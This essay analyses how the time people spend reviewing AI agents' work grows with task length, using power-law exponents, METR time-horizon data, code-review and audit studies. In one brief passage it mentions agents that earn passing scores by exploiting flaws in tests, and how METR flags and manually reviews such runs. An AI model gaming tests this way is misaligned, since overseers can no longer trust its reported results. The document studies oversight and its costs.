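# How review time grows with the length of AI-completed tasks

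## Review time, task length and growth exponents

Review time is the active time a person spends checking a finished piece of work to a stated level of assurance. It has become a practical concern for organisations that use AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing software or drafting a financial analysis, with little supervision. Suppose an agent has finished two jobs, one that would have taken a skilled person two hours and another that would have taken 80 hours, or two working weeks. A human expert must now decide whether anyone can rely on them. If the two-hour job takes half an hour to check, the 80-hour job might take 40 times as long, which is half a working week. It might also take an afternoon, if most of the work needs only a glance, or three weeks, if the expert has to reconstruct how each part depends on the others.

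### The growth exponent

Task length is the size of the work under review. People measure it as human completion time, as output size (pages or lines of code) or as a number of steps; the hours in the example are human completion time. The simplest way to relate the two quantities is a power law:

T = cL^k

In the formula T = cL^k, T is review time, L is task length, c sets the general level of effort, and k is the growth exponent. Review time grows sublinearly when k is below 1, linearly when k equals 1, and superlinearly when k is above 1. Doubling the length multiplies review time by 2^k. A hundredfold increase multiplies it by 100^k, which is 10 for k = 0.5, 100 for k = 1, and 1,000 for k = 1.5. The table applies these factors to the expert who needs half an hour to review a two-hour job.

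| Growth exponent | Review of the 80-hour job | Review of a 200-hour job (100 times the length) | Review as a share of the 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 hours | 5 hours | 2.5% |
| 1 | 20 hours | 50 hours | 25% |
| 1.5 | about 126 hours | 500 hours | 250% |

In the bottom row, the expert would do better to discard the agent's work and start again. With these numbers, checking takes as long as doing the task once the task length reaches 32 hours. This threshold rises sharply with a smaller exponent, to about 2,000 hours (roughly a working year) at 1.2 and more than two million hours at 1.1. Superlinear growth alone does not mean that checking will take longer than doing the work at task lengths an organisation would care about.

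The coefficient and the exponent can change independently, so a better agent could cut checking effort severalfold without changing the growth exponent. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) illustrates this with a model of all the human effort in AI-assisted work, from specifying the task to correcting the result. The paper simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions under four combinations of agent ability and task novelty. A regression of log effort on log task size gave exponents between 0.999 and 1.004 in every case, while effort per decision in the longest tasks ranged from 0.36 to 1.99 units. Because the simulation adds up the effort for each decision, the exponent of one follows from its design and is not evidence about real reviewers.

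Real review times may not follow a single power law. The local exponent, d ln T / d ln L, measures how fast review time T grows at a given task length L, as the percentage rise in T per one per cent rise in L. If the local exponent is 0.8 at ten hours, a task one per cent longer takes about 0.8 per cent more time to review. Under a pure power law, the local exponent equals k at every length. Otherwise it varies with length; for instance, a fixed setup time lowers it on short tasks.

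Two observations of review time T and task length L give only the average exponent between those lengths, ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(L₂/L₁). If an expert spends half an hour reviewing a two-hour task and ten hours reviewing an 80-hour task, the average exponent is 0.81. The local exponent could still be 0.5 for the shortest tasks in that range and above one for the longest, and a forecast for a 1,000-hour task depends on the exponent for the longest.

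Any such curve is also a trend across many tasks, and individual tasks scatter widely around it. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on AI in research, that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess.

### Holding assurance fixed

The exponent relating review time to task length can take almost any value, depending on how carefully reviewers check tasks of each length. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, one page of figures from three companies' filings. The first compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second just reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. A firm that checked short briefs against the filings but only read through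 long ones could easily find that review time falls as briefs get longer.

The growth exponent therefore has a definite value only once someone has fixed the assurance target, the probability with which a review must catch errors of a stated kind. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory that makes the dependence explicit. If an error is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

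where κ is the average time it takes to find. With κ at five minutes, a quarter of an hour of checking catches the error 95 per cent of the time.

Lijo does not vary the length of the document, but the analysis is easy to extend. Suppose κ grows in proportion to length, as it would if the reviewer searches at a steady pace and the error could be anywhere. A document 100 times longer then needs 1,500 minutes for the same 95 per cent chance of catching the error, so review time grows linearly at fixed assurance. Spending 150 minutes instead gives an exponent of 0.5 and a 26 per cent chance of catching the error, while spending the usual 15 minutes gives an exponent of zero and a 3 per cent chance. Both would look like economies of scale on the timesheets, which do not show the lower chance of catching the error.

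Because longer work usually contains more errors, review time also depends on whether the tolerance, meaning the errors that may remain before the work counts as unacceptable, is a share or a number. Suppose the short document contains one error on average and the long one 100, and the reviewer finds each error independently. Catching 95 per cent leaves an average of 0.05 errors in the short document and five in the long one, which is acceptable if the tolerance is a share. If it is a number, and the long document may also contain only 0.05 errors on average, the reviewer must catch 99.95 per cent of its errors. By the same formula, this takes about 3,800 minutes, some 250 times the review time of the short document, and the average exponent rises from 1 to 1.2. A share may suit typing mistakes in a manual, but a structural calculation in which any one error could bring down the building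 needs a limit on the number of errors.

Comparisons between tools should also hold the standard of checking constant. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, estimated how much of a tool's output a person must review to keep errors within a set tolerance. With a plain tool, the person had to review all of it, because nothing in the output showed which parts were safe to skip. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence reduced the figure to 49 per cent, and the tolerance held on new data in 17 of 20 configurations. Adding self-verification by the tool reduced it to 44 per cent, but errors then exceeded the tolerance, so the lower figure reflects a lower standard of checking and should not be counted as a further saving.

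In an economic model of scientific peer review, *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) distinguishes review depth, the intensity of scrutiny, from verification load, the reviewer time that scrutiny takes. A broader paper can take more time even when the reviewer examines it less deeply. In the version of the model that specifies how reviewers test a paper, the time needed for a fixed chance of confirming sound work is proportional to the paper's scope. The general model assumes only that review time must grow without limit as scope does if the review is to establish anything of value. This rules out review time that levels off but allows very slow growth, so it does not determine the exponent.

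### Hours, shares and calendar days

In ordinary use, "review time" can mean any of three quantities, which can grow at different rates. The first is total review time (T in the formula), the number of hours people spend checking. The second is T divided by human completion time, which gives checking as a share of the original work. The third is elapsed time, the calendar time from submission to decision, including waiting.

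If review time grows as L^k, where L is human completion time, then review time as a share of L scales as L^(k−1). When k is between 0 and 1, the share falls even though review hours rise. At an exponent of 0.5, for example, the expert's review time rises from half an hour on a 2-hour task to five hours on a 200-hour task, while its share drops from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Checking can therefore become a smaller part of the job while demand for checkers grows.

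The ratio of review time to task time at one task length also reveals little about the ratio at other lengths. *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), found that experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a deliverable and 404 minutes to do the task, a ratio of 27 per cent. The longest task in the benchmark would take a person 100 hours. Extrapolated from the averages, its review time would be 7 hours with an exponent of 0.5, 27 hours with an exponent of 1, and 104 hours with an exponent of 1.5. All three exponents fit the 27 per cent equally well. The 109 minutes also isn't tied to an assurance target, because the graders were ranking pieces of work against each other and had no set proportion of errors to catch.

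Elapsed time can separate from hours in either direction. Adding people shortens it. In Liang's model of a team without AI, the fastest way through a task of 50 decisions uses 10 people and takes 10 units of time; for 5,000 decisions it uses 100 people and takes 100 units. Calendar time has grown tenfold and total human effort about a hundredfold, so the calendar gives an exponent of 0.5 and the timesheets give one of about 1, for the same work. (Liang counts all effort, but the arithmetic would be the same for a team of reviewers.)

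Queues lengthen elapsed time even when each review takes no longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who delays every waiting draft by spending an extra minute on the current one. As the queue grows, the reviewer becomes more selective about which drafts to check, so congestion can lower assurance as well as delay decisions.

Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year at Meta the lines of code per human-submitted change rose by 106 per cent and the number of changes per developer by 51 per cent, while the percentage of changes reviewed within 24 hours declined. Either longer reviews or longer queues would explain the decline, so the 24-hour figure is a poor basis for estimating how active review time grows with the size of a change.

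### Where the exponent comes from

Several mechanisms can affect how review time grows with task length. Reviewers need setup time to read the brief and learn the context before they check any of the work. Checking at a constant rate, such as three minutes a page, then adds time in proportion to length. If the correctness of one step depends on an earlier step, an error in the earlier step can force the reviewer to check the later one again. Reviewers may also inspect a random sample and infer the quality of the rest. Computational complexity theory has protocols in which a prover writes an argument in a form that lets a verifier with limited time check it by reading only a small part. A reviewer may also stop when the errors that another minute of checking would likely catch no longer justify the time.

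### How much checking long AI work would need

Reviewers are already under strain. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, and found that both the number and the size of AI-assisted changes added to the burden on reviewers. Those who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 45 per cent called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Neither result isolates the effect of length, because the number and size of changes are increasing together.

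Task length is likely to matter more as agents improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow a hundredfold in two years.

Suppose a team receives 100 two-hour jobs a week and spends 50 hours checking them. If the jobs grow to 200 hours each, the same assurance will take 500 hours a week at an exponent of 0.5, 5,000 at an exponent of 1 and 50,000 at an exponent of 1.5. Under a simple rule from *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), when capacity falls short, the chance that any given claim is checked equals the available capacity divided by the required capacity. If the team still has 50 hours for review, that chance would be one in 10, one in 100 or one in 1,000, respectively.

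*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the same logic to its limit. Agents' labour grows with computing power but human oversight does not, so the share of work that people can verify tends towards zero. A low exponent would slow that decline considerably but would not prevent it unless review time stopped growing altogether or human capacity kept pace.

Much of the increase in this example comes from the team receiving more work in total. If one 200-hour job instead replaced the 100 two-hour ones, the team would still need 50 hours for review at an exponent of 1, but five hours at 0.5 and 500 at 1.5. The obvious way to reduce the 500 hours is to split the job back into two-hour pieces and review each separately, for 50 hours in all. That works only if a reviewer can judge each piece without the others. If dependencies between the pieces caused the superlinear growth, splitting the job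 won't remove them, and someone will still have to check them.

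## Three ways to measure the length of an AI's task

Splitting a 200-hour job into two-hour pieces assumes that someone knows how long each piece would have taken a person, though no person did the work. Output size and step count are easier to record, but they may not grow at the same rate as human hours. For the same set of reviews, the exponent describing how review time grows can therefore differ depending on whether task length is measured in hours, pages or steps.

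### Human completion time

The most developed method for measuring human completion time comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR timed skilled professionals on most of its test tasks, with bonuses for success and speed on the longer ones. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, times of one, two and eight hours have a geometric mean of 2.5 hours, while their ordinary average is 3.7. METR had timings for 148 tasks, and researchers estimated the lengths of another 21 from trial runs and similar tasks.

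METR then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50 per cent, because the bracket is zero when t equals h.

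The time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, in units of human time, rather than how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer actions. Running time would also be a poor measure of length for reviewers, since a faster chip would shorten it without reducing the amount of work to check.

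METR also counts only coherent work that people could not trivially divide, so it treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Studies of review time need the same rule. Apart from setup, checking 1,000 unrelated problems takes 1,000 times as long as checking one, so a dataset full of such bundles would give an exponent near one regardless of how review time grows with the length of coherent tasks.

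In May 2026, METR warned that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models did worse at work requiring judgement than at coding. For instance, when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Even on coding, an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and METR uses automatic scoring to find those failures. Time horizons therefore mostly describe work that a program can mark, which is also the work that least needs a human reviewer.

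### Errors in the hours

The human times are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed a 228-task version of METR's data, in which about four people typically attempted each task and 29 per cent of tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Such estimates are more common among the long tasks, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) points out. Because the data included few long tasks, METR's time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

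Horizons also depend on the choice of tasks and statistical model. When METR (2026) changed its task set in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. A correction METR (2026) discussed in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried.

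If every recorded task time is too long by the same factor, the coefficient c for review time changes but the growth exponent k does not. Random errors in the recorded times pull the fitted k towards zero, and errors that vary with task length also change it. METR probably introduces a length-dependent error by dropping failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues expect this to understate the longest tasks most, since people often fail at those more than half the time. Suppose the method records one hour for a task that really takes one hour, but 50 for a task that really takes 100. If review time grew linearly with the true hours, it would rise a hundredfold while the recorded time rose fiftyfold. The fitted exponent would be 1.18, and review time would appear to grow superlinearly only because of the timing error.

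Overhead distorts the measured length of short tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Familiarity with the material also affects the measurement. On problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81; another took 20 and 113. Between these two fixes, task length quadruples when measured by maintainers' time but rises by only 40 per cent when measured by contractors' time. If review time also quadrupled, the average exponent relating it to task length would be 1 using maintainers' time and 4.2 using contractors' time. A study that mixes the two kinds of timing could therefore get almost any exponent, although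 two fixes cannot establish a typical distortion, and the contractor's second fix still needed changes.

Human hours, even when measured accurately, don't track difficulty for AI evenly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller step for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If harder tasks leave more errors for a reviewer to find, the amount of checking added by a tenfold increase in hours will depend on the starting length.

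### Output size

Output size is far easier to measure. A program can count the words in a report or the changed lines in a piece of software, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same answer. Deciding what to count is harder, because automatically generated files and reformatted lines can multiply a line count while adding almost no work for a reviewer.

AI systems make this worse because they can easily lengthen or shorten a text. Suppose a reviewer needs 60 minutes to check a four-page brief, but 80 minutes after the agent pads it to eight pages by restating its findings. Measured against page count, the average exponent is 0.42, which looks like an economy of scale, though the reviewer has spent 20 extra minutes on the same findings. Compression can make the exponent negative. If an agent halves a ten-page derivation by leaving out intermediate steps, and the review takes ten hours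 instead of five because the reviewer has to reconstruct them, the exponent is −1.

Celik and Al-Hashimi argue that the length of an output doesn't show how long it will take to evaluate. They say evaluation time depends on how novel the contribution is, what evidence is available, how much the reviewer knows and the consequences of relying on the work. They add that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days.

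The argument is convincing for a single document but weaker when applied to averages, and the commentary offers no measurements. Page counts could predict a firm's average review time well, while failing badly on particular reports, if its long reports are about as novel per page as its short ones and the same people review both. Page counts are less reliable when novelty or the reviewer changes with length. A firm that sends its longest reports to its most experienced reviewers will find a lower exponent for review time against length than one that assigns reviewers at random.

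The same objection applies to hours. In episode 47 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), METR's David Rein describes a task in which the agent must find two inputs that produce the same result under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that reduces any file to a short code. Finding such a pair takes an expert quite some time, but checking it only requires running the algorithm on both inputs and comparing the results. For this task, the tiny output is a good guide to review time, unlike the long hours of work.

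### Step count

Steps are the actions or decisions that lead to the finished work, such as opening a file, running a test or choosing a method. Rein says the number of actions is close to the intuition behind METR's use of human time but is hard to put into practice. An agent's software can count tool calls exactly by logging each time the agent runs a command or uses another program, but calls vary in how much work they do. One call might list the files in a folder, and the next might run a script that makes 500 changes. Two agents can also use different numbers of calls for identical work, such as 20 and 200, depending on how their developers set them up.

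A log also includes steps that contributed nothing. Kwa and colleagues attributed 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4 to the model repeating actions that had not worked. For o1, a later model, the figure was 2 of 32 failures. If o1 took fewer steps than GPT-4 on the same task, part of the difference would come from repeating fewer failed actions.

An agent might run 400 commands and write 100,000 words of reasoning to produce a 30-line fix. Reviewers can often ignore the transcript, the full record of the run, if they only need to know whether the fix works, but not if they need to know how the agent arrived at it. METR, for example, looks for attempts in which an agent earned a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and then several people examine the flagged runs. For that review, the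 length of the transcript matters far more than the length of the fix.

### Converting one exponent into another

If output S grows with human hours H as H^b, and review time T grows with output as S^p, then T grows as H^(bp). In longer projects, a larger share of the time may go to investigation that doesn't appear in the output, which would make b less than one. If b is 0.7 and review time is linear in output, review time grows as H^0.7, so a project with 100 times the hours has about 25 times as many pages and takes about 25 times as long to review.

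Transcripts could instead grow faster than hours. If false starts accumulate on longer projects and the number of steps grows as H^1.3, reading every step at a constant rate would take about 400 times as long for the same hundredfold increase in hours. Both reviews would be linear, one in pages and the other in steps, but the time to read the transcript would grow 16 times as much.

Multiplying exponents assumes that a page takes equally long to check however much work went into it. With b at 0.7, the hours behind each page grow as H^0.3, a fourfold rise over the hundredfold range. If each page also takes four times as long to check, review time is again proportional to hours. More generally, if T grows as S^p × H^q, where q accounts for this extra effort, the exponent against hours is bp + q. The drop in pages per hour on long projects is therefore weak evidence about review time until someone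 has measured whether those pages are harder to check.

### An exact case: checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication allows an exact comparison. Multiplying two n × n matrices (grids of numbers), A and B, by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, because each of the n² entries in the answer requires n multiplications. If someone claims that a matrix C equals AB, checking the claim by recomputing every entry takes about another n³ operations. The checking grows linearly with the original work, but as the 1.5 power of the number of entries in the output.

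In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a check that takes far fewer operations. The checker makes a column r of n random zeros and ones, computes Br, multiplies that by A, and compares the resulting A(Br) with Cr. Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes about n² operations, so the three multiplications take about 3n². If C is correct, the two results always match.

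If C is wrong, ABr and Cr match at most half the time. To see why, let D = AB − C, and pick a nonzero column of D. Fix every random entry of r except the one that multiplies this column. Changing that entry from zero to one adds the column to Dr, so Dr is nonzero for at least one of the two values. Both values are equally likely, so each trial detects the error at least half the time. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss it is therefore below one in a million.

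| Matrix size n | Entries in the output | Operations to multiply | Operations for 20 trials | Checking as a share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 thousand | 1 million | 600,000 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 60 million | 6% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 6 billion | 0.6% |

From one row to the next, the output and the checking both grow a hundredfold, while the work grows a thousandfold. So checking grows in proportion to the output and as the 2/3 power of the work. The level of assurance stays the same, because 20 trials are as likely to catch a single wrong entry among 100 million as among 10 thousand.

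The exponent also depends on how the matrices are multiplied. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs roughly n^2.81 operations, and against that amount of work the exponent of the same check is 0.71. The algorithm produces the same output with less work, while the check takes as much work as before. All of these figures count a computer's arithmetic, and a human reviewer has no equivalent of the random column for most kinds of work.

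### Choosing a measure

Human completion time is the right measure for deciding whether to delegate a task, because that decision compares the time needed to check the work with the time needed to do it. The times should come from the people who would otherwise do the work. If a maintainer could fix a problem in 5 minutes, delegating it and then spending 30 minutes on review wastes the maintainer's time, even if a contractor would have needed 81 minutes to fix it.

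Output size suits a team scheduling reviews of finished documents, since the team knows the page counts when the documents arrive but would have to guess the task lengths in hours. The team should compare documents of the same kind and watch for changes in how wordy the agent is. Step count suits audits of agents' conduct, such as checking whether they cheated on a test or used data without permission, provided the agents log their steps in the same way.

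Forecasts usually need two measures, because METR's trend is in human hours while many records of review are in pages or lines. Suppose a firm finds that review time is proportional to the number of pages, and expects its projects to grow a hundredfold in hours. If the number of pages grows as hours to the power of 0.7, and the pages get no harder to check, each review will take about 25 times as long. If the firm instead assumed that review time was proportional to hours, it would predict reviews 100 times as long and plan for four times as many reviewers as it needs.

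## The fixed cost of starting a review

Page counts alone will not tell a firm how long a review takes, because reviewers spend time on it before they check the first page. They have to read the brief, learn how the work fits into a larger system and get their tools running. With a setup cost a and a unit rate b, the review time for a task of length L is

T = a + bL

Length can be in pages, lines or steps, as long as b uses the same unit.

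Suppose setup takes 30 minutes and each unit takes two minutes to check. Reviewing 10 units then takes 50 minutes, and reviewing 100 takes 230. Length grows tenfold and review time 4.6-fold, so the average exponent is ln 4.6 / ln 10, or 0.66. Reviewers check each unit at the same speed in both cases, though the two totals alone could wrongly suggest that they work more efficiently on longer tasks.

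To get the local exponent, multiply the slope of the line, b, by L/T:

d ln T / d ln L = bL / (a + bL)

This is simply the share of review time that goes on checking rather than setup.

| Units | Setup (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Review time (minutes) | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 30 | 200 | 230 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2,000 | 2,030 | 0.99 |

The local exponent is 0.5 when L equals a/b, which is 15 units here, and reaches 0.9 at nine times that length. Setup time therefore makes growth clearly sublinear only for tasks that are short relative to a/b. But a/b can be large. If a reviewer needed two weeks (80 hours) to learn a system and then two minutes to review each unit, a/b would be 2,400 units.

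Forecasts that assume the exponent stays at 0.66 underestimate the review time for longer tasks. A power law through the first two rows predicts 1,058 minutes for 1,000 units, about half the true figure. Kinniment and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months. If a firm's tasks grew at that pace, they would become about ten times longer in a year and move from the first row to the second. Distinguishing a fixed setup time from a truly low exponent requires data on reviews of many different lengths.

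Setup also affects whether a job is worth splitting. If ten people each review a tenth of the 100-unit task, and each needs the full 30 minutes of setup, they spend 500 minutes in total instead of 230. One person who reviews all ten parts in a row, and remembers the setup, still needs only 230. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment, found no difference in net review time between reviewers who received unrelated code changes tangled together and those who received them separately. The paper suggests that switching between the separate changes, or building up more context for each, may have offset any time saved.

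### When setup grows with the task

The setup time for a review is nearly fixed when a small change is made to a large system. A reviewer checking a fix to the refund function in a shop's payment software has to know how refunds work, whether the fix is 10 lines long or 20.

Longer tasks tend to spread into other parts of the system. Suppose each unit takes two minutes to review, each subsystem takes 30 minutes to learn, and the task enters a new subsystem every 20 units. A 10-unit task involves one subsystem and takes 50 minutes to review, a 100-unit task involves five and takes 350 minutes, and a 1,000-unit task involves 50 and takes 3,500 minutes. The average exponent is 0.85 over the first tenfold increase in length and exactly 1 over the second, where setup in effect adds 1.5 minutes to the review of each unit. If the system has only ten subsystems, setup stops growing at 300 minutes,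 the 1,000-unit review takes 2,300 minutes, and the exponent over the second increase is 0.82.

The same assumptions can produce superlinear growth when the reviewer already knows one subsystem. A 10-unit task inside that subsystem needs no setup and takes 20 minutes to review. The 100-unit task also involves four unfamiliar subsystems and takes 320 minutes, so review time grows with an average exponent of 1.2, although each unit still takes two minutes to check. Teams could see this pattern if they give agents short tasks in familiar code and then move on to long ones.

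Setup might also take longer when the surrounding system is larger, even if the task is the same size. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for signs of this in 92,042 review comments on code changes written by AI agents in 2,034 software projects. In 6.5 per cent of the comments, the reviewer named existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent could have used. The odds of such a comment rose by 35 per cent for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. A rise of that size would take the share from 6.5 to 8.6 per cent in a project ten times as large, so the need for outside knowledge seems to grow much more slowly than the code. Most of the rise came between small and mid-sized projects, and changes written by people showed a similar pattern.

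Comments don't reliably show setup time, though. Farrag's method misses many references, and a reviewer can spend an hour reading the surrounding code without mentioning any of it. If larger projects do need more setup, and longer tasks tend to come from larger projects, then pooling reviews from many projects will make review time seem to grow faster with task length than it does within any one project.

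### Do repeat reviews take less time?

If setup takes a long time and reviewers can reuse it, their second review of the same system should be quicker than the first. They can reuse their knowledge of the system, but they have to read a new brief for every task. For accounting firms, *Fixed Costs, Audit Production, and Audit Markets* (Gu, Simunic and Stein, 2017) distinguishes the cost of setting up one client's audit from investments such as staff training and technology, which serve many clients. Comparing a first and second review can only show the time spent learning the particular client or system, because the training and technology are already in place for the first one.

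Suppose a reviewer spends 20 of the 30 minutes of setup learning the system. A repeat review of a 10-unit task then takes 30 minutes instead of 50, or 40 per cent less. The reduction is 9 per cent for a 100-unit task and 1 per cent for a 1,000-unit task. So if the setup time is fixed, the learning effect should be easiest to see on small tasks.

Company audits are a good source of evidence on this fixed cost, because an accounting firm checks the same client's financial statements every year and records its hours. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, surveyed 97 of the larger firms for *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), and 74 replied. About 96 per cent of those expected the first year's audit to cost more than later ones, and GAO put the likely extra cost at 21 to 39 per cent. The firms had an interest in giving high figures, because the survey concerned a proposal to make companies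 change auditors regularly, and about 85 per cent of the firms thought its costs would exceed its benefits.

Records of actual hours suggest a smaller effect. *An Analysis Of Firm Level Auditor Tenure On Audit Hours* (Gist, 2008) examined 75 audits from 1991 by four international firms, controlling for each client's size, complexity and risk. In the simpler models, a firm's first three audits of a client took no more hours than later ones. Two earlier studies, of 246 and 108 audits by a single firm, also found no learning effect.

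When Gist let the effect vary with client size, some learning appeared at smaller clients, as the setup model predicts. The equation implies that a first audit takes 19 per cent more hours than a fourth or later one at a client with $5 million in assets, but 18 per cent fewer at the median client, with $68 million. Setup time can shrink towards zero as a share of the total, but it can't make a first audit shorter than a later one. The first-year terms in the equation for total hours were not statistically significant, and only about nine of the 75 audits were first audits, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Gist concluded that any learning was too small to matter economically.

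*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) covers 17,903 annual audits of 3,333 US-listed companies between 2008 and 2014, including 431 changes of audit firm. Comparisons of each company with itself over time show that a new firm spent about 10 per cent more hours in its first year, or about 650 hours on the median audit of 6,530 hours. The excess shrank to about 3 per cent by the fifth year.

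Some of those hours may be spent on problems in the accounts rather than on setup, since such problems may be why companies change auditors. Outgoing firms also spent about 8 per cent more hours than usual in the year before a change, even though they already knew the client.

This objection applies less to changes of lead partner within a firm, because US rules require a change at least every five years. Gipper and colleagues found that total hours were 2.3 per cent higher in a new partner's first year than in the third. This understates the full setup time, because the firm keeps its files and much of its team. The new partner's own hours rose in the first year only at smaller clients, by about 6 per cent. At larger clients, the combined hours of all partners rose in the old partner's final year instead, which suggests that the successor was already learning the job. If so, a comparison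 of first-year hours misses part of the setup at larger clients.

Two other studies of partner changes support the idea that client knowledge takes time to acquire. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Planning and Pricing* (Bedard and Johnstone, 2010) found that one large firm planned more work after a change of partner. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (Sharma, Tanyi and Litt, 2017) found that audit reports took longer to appear after mandatory rotation, especially at larger clients. This could mean that setup takes longer at larger clients, but the delay is elapsed time and may include waiting.

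Even the 10 per cent figure has little effect on the growth exponent. If all of it were setup, and the rest of the audit grew in proportion to the client, the local exponent of a first-year audit would be 1/1.10, or 0.91. The range from GAO's survey would give exponents of 0.72 to 0.83. Audit hours grow much more slowly than client size, so most of that gap must come from something other than the time spent learning about a new client. Most code reviews are far shorter than a 6,530-hour audit, and setup could easily be a larger share of them.

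Audit hours could also understate the setup time. According to *Planned audit hours* (2001), auditors often base their plans on the previous year's hours, so a team that has got to know the client may use the time it saves on other checks. The University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long* summarises research by Bell, Causholli and Knechel on 265 US audits, in which first-year audits took more hours than later ones but received lower quality ratings from the firm's own reviewers. Bringing them up to the same standard would presumably have taken even longer.

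### Reviewers who know the code

Programmers describe learning the code as a central part of review. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that understanding the code and the change was the key aspect of reviewing at Microsoft. *The Factors of Code Reviewing Process to Ensure Software Quality* (2021) describes a survey of Mozilla developers in which more than 90 per cent said that the size of a change affected review time, and about 70 per cent said that the reviewer's experience did. Most also said that becoming familiar with the code was a challenge.

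The largest study of familiarity measured the usefulness of comments rather than review time. Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, trained a program to recognise comments that a change's author would find useful, and ran it on about 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews at Microsoft. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32 to 37 per cent of their comments were useful, compared with 65 to 71 per cent for people who had reviewed it before. The share rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, report a similar rise at Microsoft, from 33 per cent with no prior exposure to about 67 per cent by the third review.

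Bosu and colleagues suggest that newcomers ask questions to understand the code, or report false problems because they don't know the design. The questions are a form of setup, though the program would usually have counted them as not useful. So the figures show that newcomers have a lot to learn, but not how long it takes them. Studies of review duration don't settle this either. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) lists a reviewer's activity and past interactions among the main predictors of duration, but duration there means the total time a change takes to get through review, including waiting.

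Reviewers who don't know a system could need more time before they start checking, more time per line, or both, and the difference matters for long tasks. If they need an extra hour to learn the system, that adds an hour to a review of any length, but if they check each line at half the speed, the checking time doubles and the delay grows with the length of the work.

Outside contractors took 76 minutes longer than the maintainers on the first of the two fixes to METR's own code and 93 minutes longer on the second, although the second took the maintainers four times as long. That looks more like a setup time of about an hour and a half than a slower rate of work. The evidence is weak, because there were only two fixes and the contractors were writing code rather than reviewing it. The same comparison could be made for review by timing newcomers and regular reviewers on short and long changes,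 to see whether the gap stays constant in minutes or grows with the length of the change.

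## Inspection at a constant cost per step

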